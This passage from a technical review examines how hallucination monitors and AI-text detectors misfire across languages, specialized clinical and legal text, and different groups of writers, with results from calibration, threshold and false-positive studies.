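AUROC is the same because it depends only on how true and false statements rank within one language, and adding a point to every score doesn't change that ranking. Even pooling equal numbers of statements from both languages would lower it only to 0.90. If scores in language B were one point lower than in A, the monitor would raise almost no false alarms in B but would catch only 26 percent of the false statements.

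Zhou, Resck and colleagues found shifts of this kind in reward models, which score how good a response is. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B picked the better of two responses 93 percent of the time in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian. With a single threshold for all languages, it accepted 23 percent of the English responses and 67 percent of their Ukrainian translations. Across the reward models, responses in languages with less text on the web tended to get better scores. A monitor based on such a model would therefore flag too little in those languages, whereas a surprisal monitor would tend to flag too much.

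### False alarm rates at a fixed threshold

The closest measurements of false alarms by language come from decision models, which give a probability to each option in a list. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages. The models chose among 59 things the user might want. If the top option had a probability of at least 0.9, the system acted on it, and otherwise it passed the request to a person. A false alarm is a request that was passed to a person even though the model's top option was correct.

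| False positive rate | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-6-luna | 28% | 49% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 18% | 46% |
| Perplexity Decider | 15% | 35% |

In one example, gpt-6-luna correctly interpreted "hey siri what's the time" in three languages. Its probability was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English request passed.

When Yao and colleagues looked only at requests that a model had understood in both English and the other language, the English version still passed more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Harder requests therefore don't fully explain the difference. Awkward translations into other languages don't fully explain it either, because requests that native speakers of 16 African languages had written passed less often than their human translations into English, by 25 to 33 points.

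These figures are about recognizing what a user wants, and a monitor of factual claims could have quite different rates. In gpt-6-luna, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, a common measure of calibration, didn't differ detectably between English and any other language, so it didn't reveal the problem.

A threshold set in English can also let through more errors in other languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 decision models in 14 languages. They set each model's threshold so that 95 percent of the English answers it accepted were correct. In Tamil, the same thresholds accepted fewer answers (80 percent instead of 85), and only 90 percent of those were correct. Outside English, confidence fell on average only half as much as accuracy. Confidence can therefore be too high overall even when the threshold rejects many correct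 answers.

Consistent answers can also be misleading. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025), a small Llama model was least accurate in Thai, yet the gap in frequency between its top two answers was larger in Thai than in any other language. A monitor that measures disagreement between samples would have flagged little.

Some thresholds carry over to other languages. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026) describes a system that detects from a recording whether a speaker has finished. With the threshold set to give 5 percent false alarms in one language, the rate in other languages stayed between 3.5 and 6.5 percent. The system uses sound instead of text, so this result is only weak evidence about surprisal, but it shows that a large shift in the false alarm rate isn't inevitable.

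### Instruction tuning and the middle layers

Instruction tuning can change a model's confidence even in languages that are missing from the tuning data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three models and tested them on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, confidence rose but accuracy stayed the same. Across all 42 languages, tuning on one dataset raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 33 to 37 percent but also raised its calibration error from 0.05 to 0.32.

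Label smoothing almost completely prevented this increase. During ordinary training, the target probability is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Label smoothing takes a small share of the correct token's probability, here a tenth, and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary, which discourages extreme confidence. It lowered the tuned Gemma model's calibration error to 0.04 with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvements were smaller in other models, and Huang and colleagues didn't test whether smoothing helps tell right answers from wrong ones.

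In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families in more than 100 languages and found that the direction of the error depends on the model. Llama 3 was well calibrated in English, with an error of 4.6 percentage points, but its error averaged 23.1 points in other languages, where it tended to be underconfident. Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language, including English. With the same threshold, Llama 3 would tend to cause false alarms outside English, while Aya's errors would tend to go undetected.

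The underconfidence seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding of overconfidence in every language. The results may differ partly because the teams measured confidence differently. Huang's team divided the answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, while Zhou's team, at least when comparing layers, used the answer's probability among all tokens in the vocabulary. If a model gives some of its probability in Hindi to other ways of starting the answer, only Zhou's measure falls, and the drop would again reflect competing wordings rather than doubt about the answer.

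Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also applied the model's output step to each earlier layer and recorded the probability that the layer gave to the model's final answer. Calibration was best at the last layer in English, but somewhat earlier in nearly all other languages, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3. The team suggests that the last layers adapt the prediction to English, which dominates the training data. The table shows calibration error in percentage points and AUROC, averaged over 15 languages.

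| Source of the confidence score | Llama 3, error | Llama 3, AUROC | Aya, error | Aya, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4 | 0.64 | 24.4 | 0.68 |
| Best single layer | 14.3 | 0.71 | 17.6 | 0.67 |
| Average of several good layers | 11.8 | 0.74 | 13.1 | 0.69 |
| Good layers chosen for each language | 6.0 | 0.73 | 11.4 | 0.68 |

For Llama 3, confidence scores from the earlier layers also rank right and wrong answers better, which recalibrating the last layer could not do, while for Aya they improve only the scale of the scores. When Llama 3 wrote out its answers instead of choosing an option, selecting layers by language halved the calibration error on mathematics problems outside English, from 38 to 19 points. On general questions, the error fell only from 26 to 21. In English, it rose by about 3 points on both types of question. The method also requires access to the model's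 internal states, which users of most commercial models don't have.

### A threshold for each language

The most direct remedy for false alarms is to set a separate threshold for each language. Choosing a threshold for a given false positive rate requires only statements known to be true. In the example of languages A and B, the developer would score a sample of true statements in B and choose the value that 5 percent of them exceed, which is about 4.6. With only 100 statements, the real false positive rate could easily be 3 or 7 percent.

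A new threshold can't make up for a score that ranks answers less accurately in one language. In the example, it gives both languages the same performance because their AUROC is the same. But Du and colleagues found that AUROC fell from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil. When they raised the Tamil threshold until 95 percent of accepted answers were correct, they could accept only 60 percent of all answers. About 200 labeled items per language were enough to bring accuracy on new items close to the target. Yao and colleagues also fitted a threshold to each language, aiming for a 5 percent error rate among accepted answers. All three of their models still accepted a larger share of requests in English than in the average other language, by 17 to 19 percentage points.

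A model makes fewer decisions under stricter guarantees. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a decision model called Laya in 51 language varieties, using 1,000 calibration items for each. The simplest method of choosing a threshold kept its reliability guarantee in only 3 varieties. The most cautious method kept it in 35, but Laya then made a median of only 45 decisions per 1,000 requests.

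Zhou, Resck and colleagues subtracted each language's average shift from its reward-model scores, which is equivalent to using a separate threshold for each language. The gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates across languages fell from 33 to 12 points. The rest remained because the spread of scores also differs between languages and some items shift more than others.

Separate thresholds also require the monitor to identify the language, which is difficult when a text mixes two. Zhou, Resck and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, and a standard language detector labeled 44 percent of these texts as English. With the English threshold, the reward model accepted 75 percent of the mixed texts, compared with 50 percent of the texts in either language alone when each language had its own threshold.

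### Training data, clustering and translation

For detectors that learn from examples, training on data in the target language is the best-supported remedy. It brought the classifiers tested by Datta and colleagues almost back to the level of those trained on one language. Yao and colleagues found an average gap of only 1.8 points in a classifier fine-tuned on all 51 languages, although it made more errors than the decision models. Such data helps less when the underlying model is weak in the language. In 81 fine-tuning runs by Du and colleagues, a few thousand items in the target language reduced large accuracy losses but didn't eliminate them, and adding more than 2,000 items brought little further benefit. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), a detector that reads hidden states, did nearly as well in French as in English but worst in Amharic, which is rare in the training data of the models it monitors.

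Semantic entropy needs a way to group answers that works in every language. Datta and colleagues replaced the usual entailment model with LaBSE, which turns sentences from many languages into vectors, and grouped answers whose vectors had a similarity above 0.75. This could group two spellings of Kingstown together, but it could also group conflicting answers, because sentences with similar vectors can differ in meaning. They didn't compare LaBSE with other ways of grouping, and semantic entropy still lost more AUROC on capitals than the classifiers did.

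*Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) compares the perplexity of a passage under several models, each specialized in a different language, and looks for places where the models diverge, instead of applying a fixed threshold to one model's surprisal. A false claim about Italy, for example, should be more surprising to a model specialized in Italian than to the others. The method requires no training, but its accuracy is limited even in Italian and Catalan, where it performed best. In Italian, the text that was both flagged and wrong made up 42 percent of all the text that was either flagged or wrong.

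In tests by Yao and colleagues, translating everything into English before scoring reduced the gap in passing rates at the 0.9 threshold to about 1 point. This works for a user's request, but it is riskier for factual claims because the monitor would score the translator's words instead of the model's own, and translation may change names. Some translation programs that Datta and colleagues tried turned the company name Future Shop into the Hindi for "shop of the future".

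Machine translation also inflates models' scores on multilingual tests. Du and colleagues gave their models the same reading questions in human translations and in translations by a language model. The models answered 94.1 percent of the human versions correctly and 97.7 percent of the machine versions, compared with 98.8 percent in English. The machine versions probably stay closer to the English wording, which makes them easier for the models. A false positive rate measured on machine-translated statements could therefore underestimate the rate for text that people write in the language.

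## False alarms on specialized and unusual writing

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 statements, of which 5 percent are false. If it catches 80 percent of the 500 false statements and flags 10 percent of the 9,500 true ones, it produces 400 correct flags and 950 false alarms. If specialized wording doubles the false positive rate, the false alarms rise to 1,900, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 30 to 17 percent.

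The balance between the two depends on two ratios:

correct flags / false alarms = (false statements / true statements) × (recall / false positive rate)

The example has one false statement for every 19 true ones, and recall is 8 times the false positive rate. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the monitor's false positive rate would have to be 4.2 percent.

The same monitor would therefore have very different precision on different systems. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that look up legal texts before they answer. The best hallucinated in less than 10 percent of responses and the worst in nearly half. With the recall and false positive rate from the example, 89 percent of flags would be correct if half the responses contained a hallucination, but 47 percent if a tenth did.

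The doubling is only an illustration. Recent tests on medical and legal text measure how well uncertainty scores find errors, but they don't show how much a threshold chosen on general text would need to change for such text.

### Clinical and legal text

Hospital discharge summaries are full of drug names and diagnoses, and usually only a small part of the text is wrong. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) tested eight existing uncertainty scores on 200 summaries, half written by doctors and half by language models. Two medical experts had marked every passage that the patient's hospital record did not support. These passages made up 7.3 percent of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.1 percent in the models' summaries. For the monitor from the example, 39 percent of flags would be correct on the doctors' summaries and 14 percent on the models'.

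Real scores did much worse than that monitor. The entropy of the prediction at each token had an AUROC of 0.43 to 0.54, about the same as guessing. With a score like this, catching 80 percent of the unsupported tokens would mean flagging roughly 80 percent of the supported ones. The main reason is probably that unsupported passages read like any other discharge summary. For example, one summary tells the patient to continue a home dose of metoprolol and simvastatin, two common drugs, but nothing in the record supports this. Unfamiliar vocabulary is a less likely explanation, because both models had extra training on biomedical text.

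Xiao and colleagues got better results by running each summary through a model twice, with and without the hospital record. The increase in a token's log-probability when the record is included is its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the record.

Suppose the record mentions a rare drug and raises the probability of its name from 0.0001 to 0.1, while the name of a common drug that isn't in the record stays at 0.2. The rare name still has the higher surprisal, 3.3 bits against 2.3, but its PMI with the record is about 10 bits, while the common name's is zero. A word that the record supports can also have a low PMI if it was easy to predict without the record, so PMI can't serve as a monitor by itself. Xiao and colleagues fed it to a trained classifier along with up to several hundred other signals.

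The best version of this classifier ranked tokens very well, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94. Its average precision across all levels of recall was 50 to 55 percent on the doctors' summaries, but only 23 to 29 percent on the models' summaries, where errors were rarer. At that precision, about three quarters of its flags on the models' summaries would be false alarms. The training and test summaries came from the same hospital, so precision could be lower elsewhere.

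Token probabilities can still contribute to a medical detector. In *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025), entropy and the log-probabilities of low-ranking tokens helped a trained classifier find statements where a model's predictions were uncertain. They helped less with false statements to which one model gave a high probability. The classifier caught those by comparing the predictions of five models, since the other models usually gave them a low probability. These results are compatible with the poor results for entropy on discharge summaries, where entropy was the only signal and the scoring model had not written the text.

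Legal errors can also sound right. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gives the example of attributing a legal standard to the wrong authority. Every phrase in such a sentence may be familiar from real judgments, so its surprisal could easily be low. Checking text against sources avoids this problem but produces its own false alarms. The detector in *HalluDetect* (2025), built for a legal chatbot, flagged a name and an email address in a draft notice because it failed to take the conversation into account.

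### Rare concepts and invented medical codes

If rare medical terms caused hallucinations, it would make sense for a monitor to flag them. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, using SNOMED CT, a standard catalog that gives each clinical concept a numerical code. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign codes to phrases in 68 discharge summaries. They counted a code as a hallucination if it did not exist in the current US edition of the catalog.

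When the models worked from memory, 11 to 19 percent of the codes they gave did not exist. Born and colleagues measured how common each concept is by counting concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its rate of invented codes was −0.04, which is statistically significant but accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variance. The frequency of the exact phrase had no significant correlation with hallucination, so the models invented codes for misspellings and one-off abbreviations about as often as for standard terms.

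This result may not contradict the studies of long-tail entities, in which models made more mistakes about rare things, because the two kinds of frequency are different. A common diagnosis appears in many hospital notes, but few of those notes are likely to include its SNOMED code, so a model could know the diagnosis well and hardly ever have seen the code. The correlation may also be low because a few concepts are extremely common, which can hide a relationship if the calculation uses raw counts. The study counted only codes that don't exist, so it doesn't show whether models choose the wrong *existing* code more often for rare concepts.

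Flagging rare terms would find few additional invented codes and produce many false alarms, while looking up each code in the catalog would find all the invented ones. When Born and colleagues had the models choose from five codes retrieved from the catalog, invented codes almost disappeared, but the models still often chose a real code that was wrong.

### When unfamiliar text has low perplexity

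Specialized text doesn't always have higher perplexity than ordinary text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested whether perplexity could detect text from outside a model's training domain. They trained one model to summarize BBC news and another to translate English news into French, then gave both models other kinds of text. The table shows the AUROC for using perplexity to distinguish the new domain from the training domain. A value below 0.5 means that text from the new domain tended to have lower perplexity.

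| Task and new domain | Perplexity of the output | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Summaries: Reddit stories | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Translation: medicine | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Translation: computing | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Translation: law | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Translation: the Koran | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Perplexity was lower than usual on medical, computing and legal text, possibly because it was measured on the models' own output, and a model can respond to unfamiliar text with a predictable phrase. For example, the summarizer often produced "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of a CNN article. The legal text may also not have been very new to the models, since it shared more of its words with the training data than any other test set did.

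The relative distance in the last column is calculated from the model's hidden states, not from token probabilities. It is their distance from the states typical of the training domain minus their distance from those typical of general text. It was much better than perplexity at detecting every new domain in the table except law.

These models were small by today's standards, and each had a single task. But where specialized text lowers surprisal, the main risk is missing errors rather than raising false alarms.

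### Detectors that flag predictable text

Some detectors treat low perplexity as the warning sign. Language models tend to write more predictably than people, so a program that looks for machine-written text can flag any text that a model finds easy to predict. Common wording then triggers the alarm, and rare wording escapes it. (Perplexity filters on prompts work the other way round and block improbable text, which can stop gibberish meant to manipulate a model but also harmless prompts with unusual wording.)

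The best-known evidence that such detectors are biased comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which is included as a chapter in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026). They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English exam, and on 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5.1 percent of the American ones. All seven flagged the same fifth of the TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the rest.

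Liang's team then had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like those of a native speaker. The detectors flagged far fewer of these essays, even though a machine had now edited them. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their perplexity fell and the detectors flagged more of them. This is good evidence that vocabulary affected the results.

The comparison between the two groups is harder to interpret. Chinese students taking an English exam and American eighth graders differ in age and assignment as well as native language, and any of these could affect how predictable their essays are.

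### How mistakes and editing change the score

A limited vocabulary makes text easier to predict, but spelling and grammar mistakes make it harder. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found that mistakes had the larger effect in Czech. They measured average surprisal per token, which they call entropy, with a small Llama model. They used the same model to score the English essays from the 2023 study, which are included in the table.

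| Essays | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| English: TOEFL and eighth graders | 2.50 | 2.99 |
| Czech: students of Czech and schoolchildren | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Czech: proficient writers and pupils aged 16 to 18 | 2.97 | 2.85 |

The English result matches the original study, so the newer scoring model doesn't explain why the Czech result is reversed. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that Czech has more complex word endings, which give learners more chances to make mistakes. The difference between the two advanced groups wasn't significant, and each group had only 29 essays.

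The researchers then tested three detectors and found no consistent bias against non-native writers of Czech. The commercial detector Plagramme flagged 2 percent of the learners' essays and 1 percent of the schoolchildren's. A detector based on RobeCzech, a Czech language model, flagged far more essays but did not consistently flag one group more than the other.

The type of text mattered much more than the writer's native language. The researchers also ran the detectors on abstracts of university theses written before ChatGPT. A simple detector based on word counts, trained mostly on news and magazines, flagged 80 percent of the abstracts but only 1 percent of human-written texts similar to its training data. RobeCzech flagged 66 percent of the abstracts, and Plagramme flagged 4 percent.

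Non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but are a different character, also affected the results. The schoolchildren's essays contained them, and when the researchers replaced them, the share of these essays that RobeCzech correctly accepted as human fell from 72 to 42 percent. The training data contained no such spaces, so Al Ali and colleagues suggest that the detector had learned to treat rare tokens in general as a sign of a human writer.

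Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared original and edited versions of the same documents instead of comparing different groups of writers. They collected 135,389 documents by non-native writers of English, mostly academic papers and application essays, along with versions corrected by professional editors, and ran 13 detectors on both. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates ranged from about 0 to 100 percent.

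The highest rates are weak evidence about the detectors, because they depend on how Park and colleagues converted each score to a common scale. For example, the detector based on average log-probability flags any text with an average surprisal below 5 nats (a perplexity of 148). The essays in the Czech study averaged about 2.5 to 3.5 nats under a different model, so it isn't surprising that the detector flagged nearly every document.

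Comparing each document before and after editing is more informative. Editing raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT from 25 to 30 percent but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 22 to 9 percent. (Another table in the paper, also for documents from before ChatGPT, gives 25 to 32 percent and 17 to 8 percent.) Heavier editing generally caused larger changes in the same directions. The scores based directly on token probability moved toward "machine-written", as one would expect if editors remove mistakes and so make the text more predictable.

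This seems to conflict with the TOEFL experiment, in which better English made detectors less likely to flag essays as AI-generated. The kind of editing may explain the difference. In the TOEFL experiment, ChatGPT was told to improve the word choices, which probably introduced less common words. The professional editors corrected grammar and improved clarity while preserving the author's meaning, and their edits hardly changed the variety of vocabulary.

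AI editing can also make detectors more likely to flag people's writing, the opposite of its effect in the TOEFL experiment. *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) describes a study of letters to a dermatology journal. After ChatGPT polished the letters for readability, detectors flagged 75 to 85 percent of them, regardless of the writers' language background. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) reports that the detectors had classified 97 to 100 percent of the originals as human. Du and Koga object that the study treated writers at American institutions as native speakers, though many are not. Whether these flags are false alarms depends on what the detector is for, since people wrote the letters but a model chose some of the words.

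### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics report being wrongly accused of using AI. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested a detector for bias against autistic writers on about 60,000 Reddit posts. They compared posts from forums for autistic people with personal posts from general forums. OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognize text from GPT-2.

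The detector flagged 1.9 percent of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5 percent of the others. It flagged shorter posts more often, and the posts from the autism forums were shorter on average. When Chambers and Kelley dropped posts under 300 words and cut the rest to that length, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 percent.

Low perplexity doesn't explain this difference, because the posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average, and the difference remained after the researchers corrected for perplexity, sentence length and word length. The different topics discussed on the autism forums might contribute. The researchers also had to infer who was autistic from the choice of forum, and some of the newer posts may be machine-written. The detector is so old that the result is weak evidence about the ones schools use now.

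### The missing denominator

Formal writing by native speakers is also easy to predict. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that detectors flag it because they leave out half of the calculation. The proper test of whether a machine wrote a text compares two probabilities:

evidence for a machine = P(text | machine writer) / P(text | human writer)

A detector that uses only perplexity roughly measures how probable a text is as machine writing, but doesn't compare that with how probable it is as human writing. It therefore can't distinguish text that is typical of machines from text that is typical of everyone. The correction is to adjust for a background probability, as SLOR does, but to base it on human writing instead of word frequency.

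The table illustrates the difference with invented surprisals, in bits per token. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio, averaged over the tokens.

| Text | Under a general language model | Under a model of human writing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Formal essay by a person | 2.6 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| Informal post by a person | 4.2 | 3.8 | −0.4 |

A detector that flags surprisal below 3 bits catches both the machine-written text and the formal essay, which is even more predictable. Flagging differences above 0.4 bits instead catches only the machine-written text.

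Smirnov tested this by gradually adding the denominator back. The share of comparisons in which a person's formal essay looked more machine-like than a person's informal text fell from 0.78 to 0.51, where 0.5 means no preference. Another test used a denominator from a version of GPT-2 trained on human writing. At the weight that worked best, it raised the AUROC for distinguishing machine text from human writing. The AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.99 for *New York Times* articles and from 0.81 to 0.91 for formal student essays.

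Trained classifiers have the same problem, although they don't calculate perplexity. A threshold that is reasonable for one kind of writing can cause many false alarms on another, as it can across languages. Smirnov set eight detectors to each flag 5 percent of informal human writing. At those thresholds, four of them flagged 71 to 98 percent of formal student essays by native speakers, and the other four flagged 2 to 12 percent.

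Detectors often have to recognize text from language models that were not in their training data. The correction can make them worse at this, because predictability is the feature that carries over best to new models. When Smirnov's main detector was set to catch 90 percent of the text from such models, it also flagged 69 percent of formal human writing from new sources. Six types of fix either left this bias in place or made the detector worse at recognizing new models. Smirnov proves that changing the threshold cannot make the false positive rates equal, but the proof assumes that the detector judges human writing only by how predictable it is. Training on examples of formal human writing helped, though it could increase false alarms for other groups.

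### Why the studies of non-native writers disagree

The studies differ widely on who is at risk. The table shows false positive rates, in percent, for a group that might face bias and for a comparison group.

| Study | Groups | Detector | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | TOEFL essays; US eighth graders | Seven detectors, 2023 | 61.3 | 5.1 |
| Al Ali and colleagues | The same essays | Plagramme | 23.1 | 0 |
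| Al Ali and colleagues | Learners of Czech; Czech schoolchildren | Plagramme | 2 | 1 |
| Smirnov | Learners of English; formal essays by native speakers | Smirnov's own | 0.1 | 8.0 |

The disagreement is partly due to the choice of comparison group. Eighth graders write less predictably than adults, so nearly any other group looks machine-like by comparison. In the Czech data, more advanced writers had lower average surprisal in both groups. Smirnov compared learners with native speakers who write formally and found a higher false positive rate for the native speakers.

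Grammar mistakes can also affect detectors' scores. Smirnov found that correcting the grammar of learners' essays raised their average score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learners who make many mistakes may therefore be less likely to be falsely flagged than learners who write simple but correct English.

The threshold can matter more than either of these. At its default threshold, Smirnov's detector flagged 46.5 percent of texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, but it flagged none at the threshold used for the table, which catches 90 percent of machine-written text of a familiar kind. A study that reports only one threshold could therefore find a severe bias or none, depending on which one it used.

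The studies also disagree about whether newer detectors still depend on predictability. Al Ali and colleagues found only weak correlations between average surprisal and the scores of their three detectors, and concluded that these detectors don't rely on it. Smirnov found that a detector can have its own internal measure of how typical a text is, which perplexity from a separate model captures poorly. Matching human and machine texts on this internal measure lowered the detector's AUROC on text from new models from 0.85 to 0.58, while matching them on the separate model's perplexity lowered it only to 0.83. A detector may therefore still be flagging predictable writing even if its scores correlate only weakly with another model's surprisal. Plagramme's scores on the English essays had almost no correlation with surprisal, yet it flagged nearly a quarter of the TOEFL essays, and the reason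 remains unclear.
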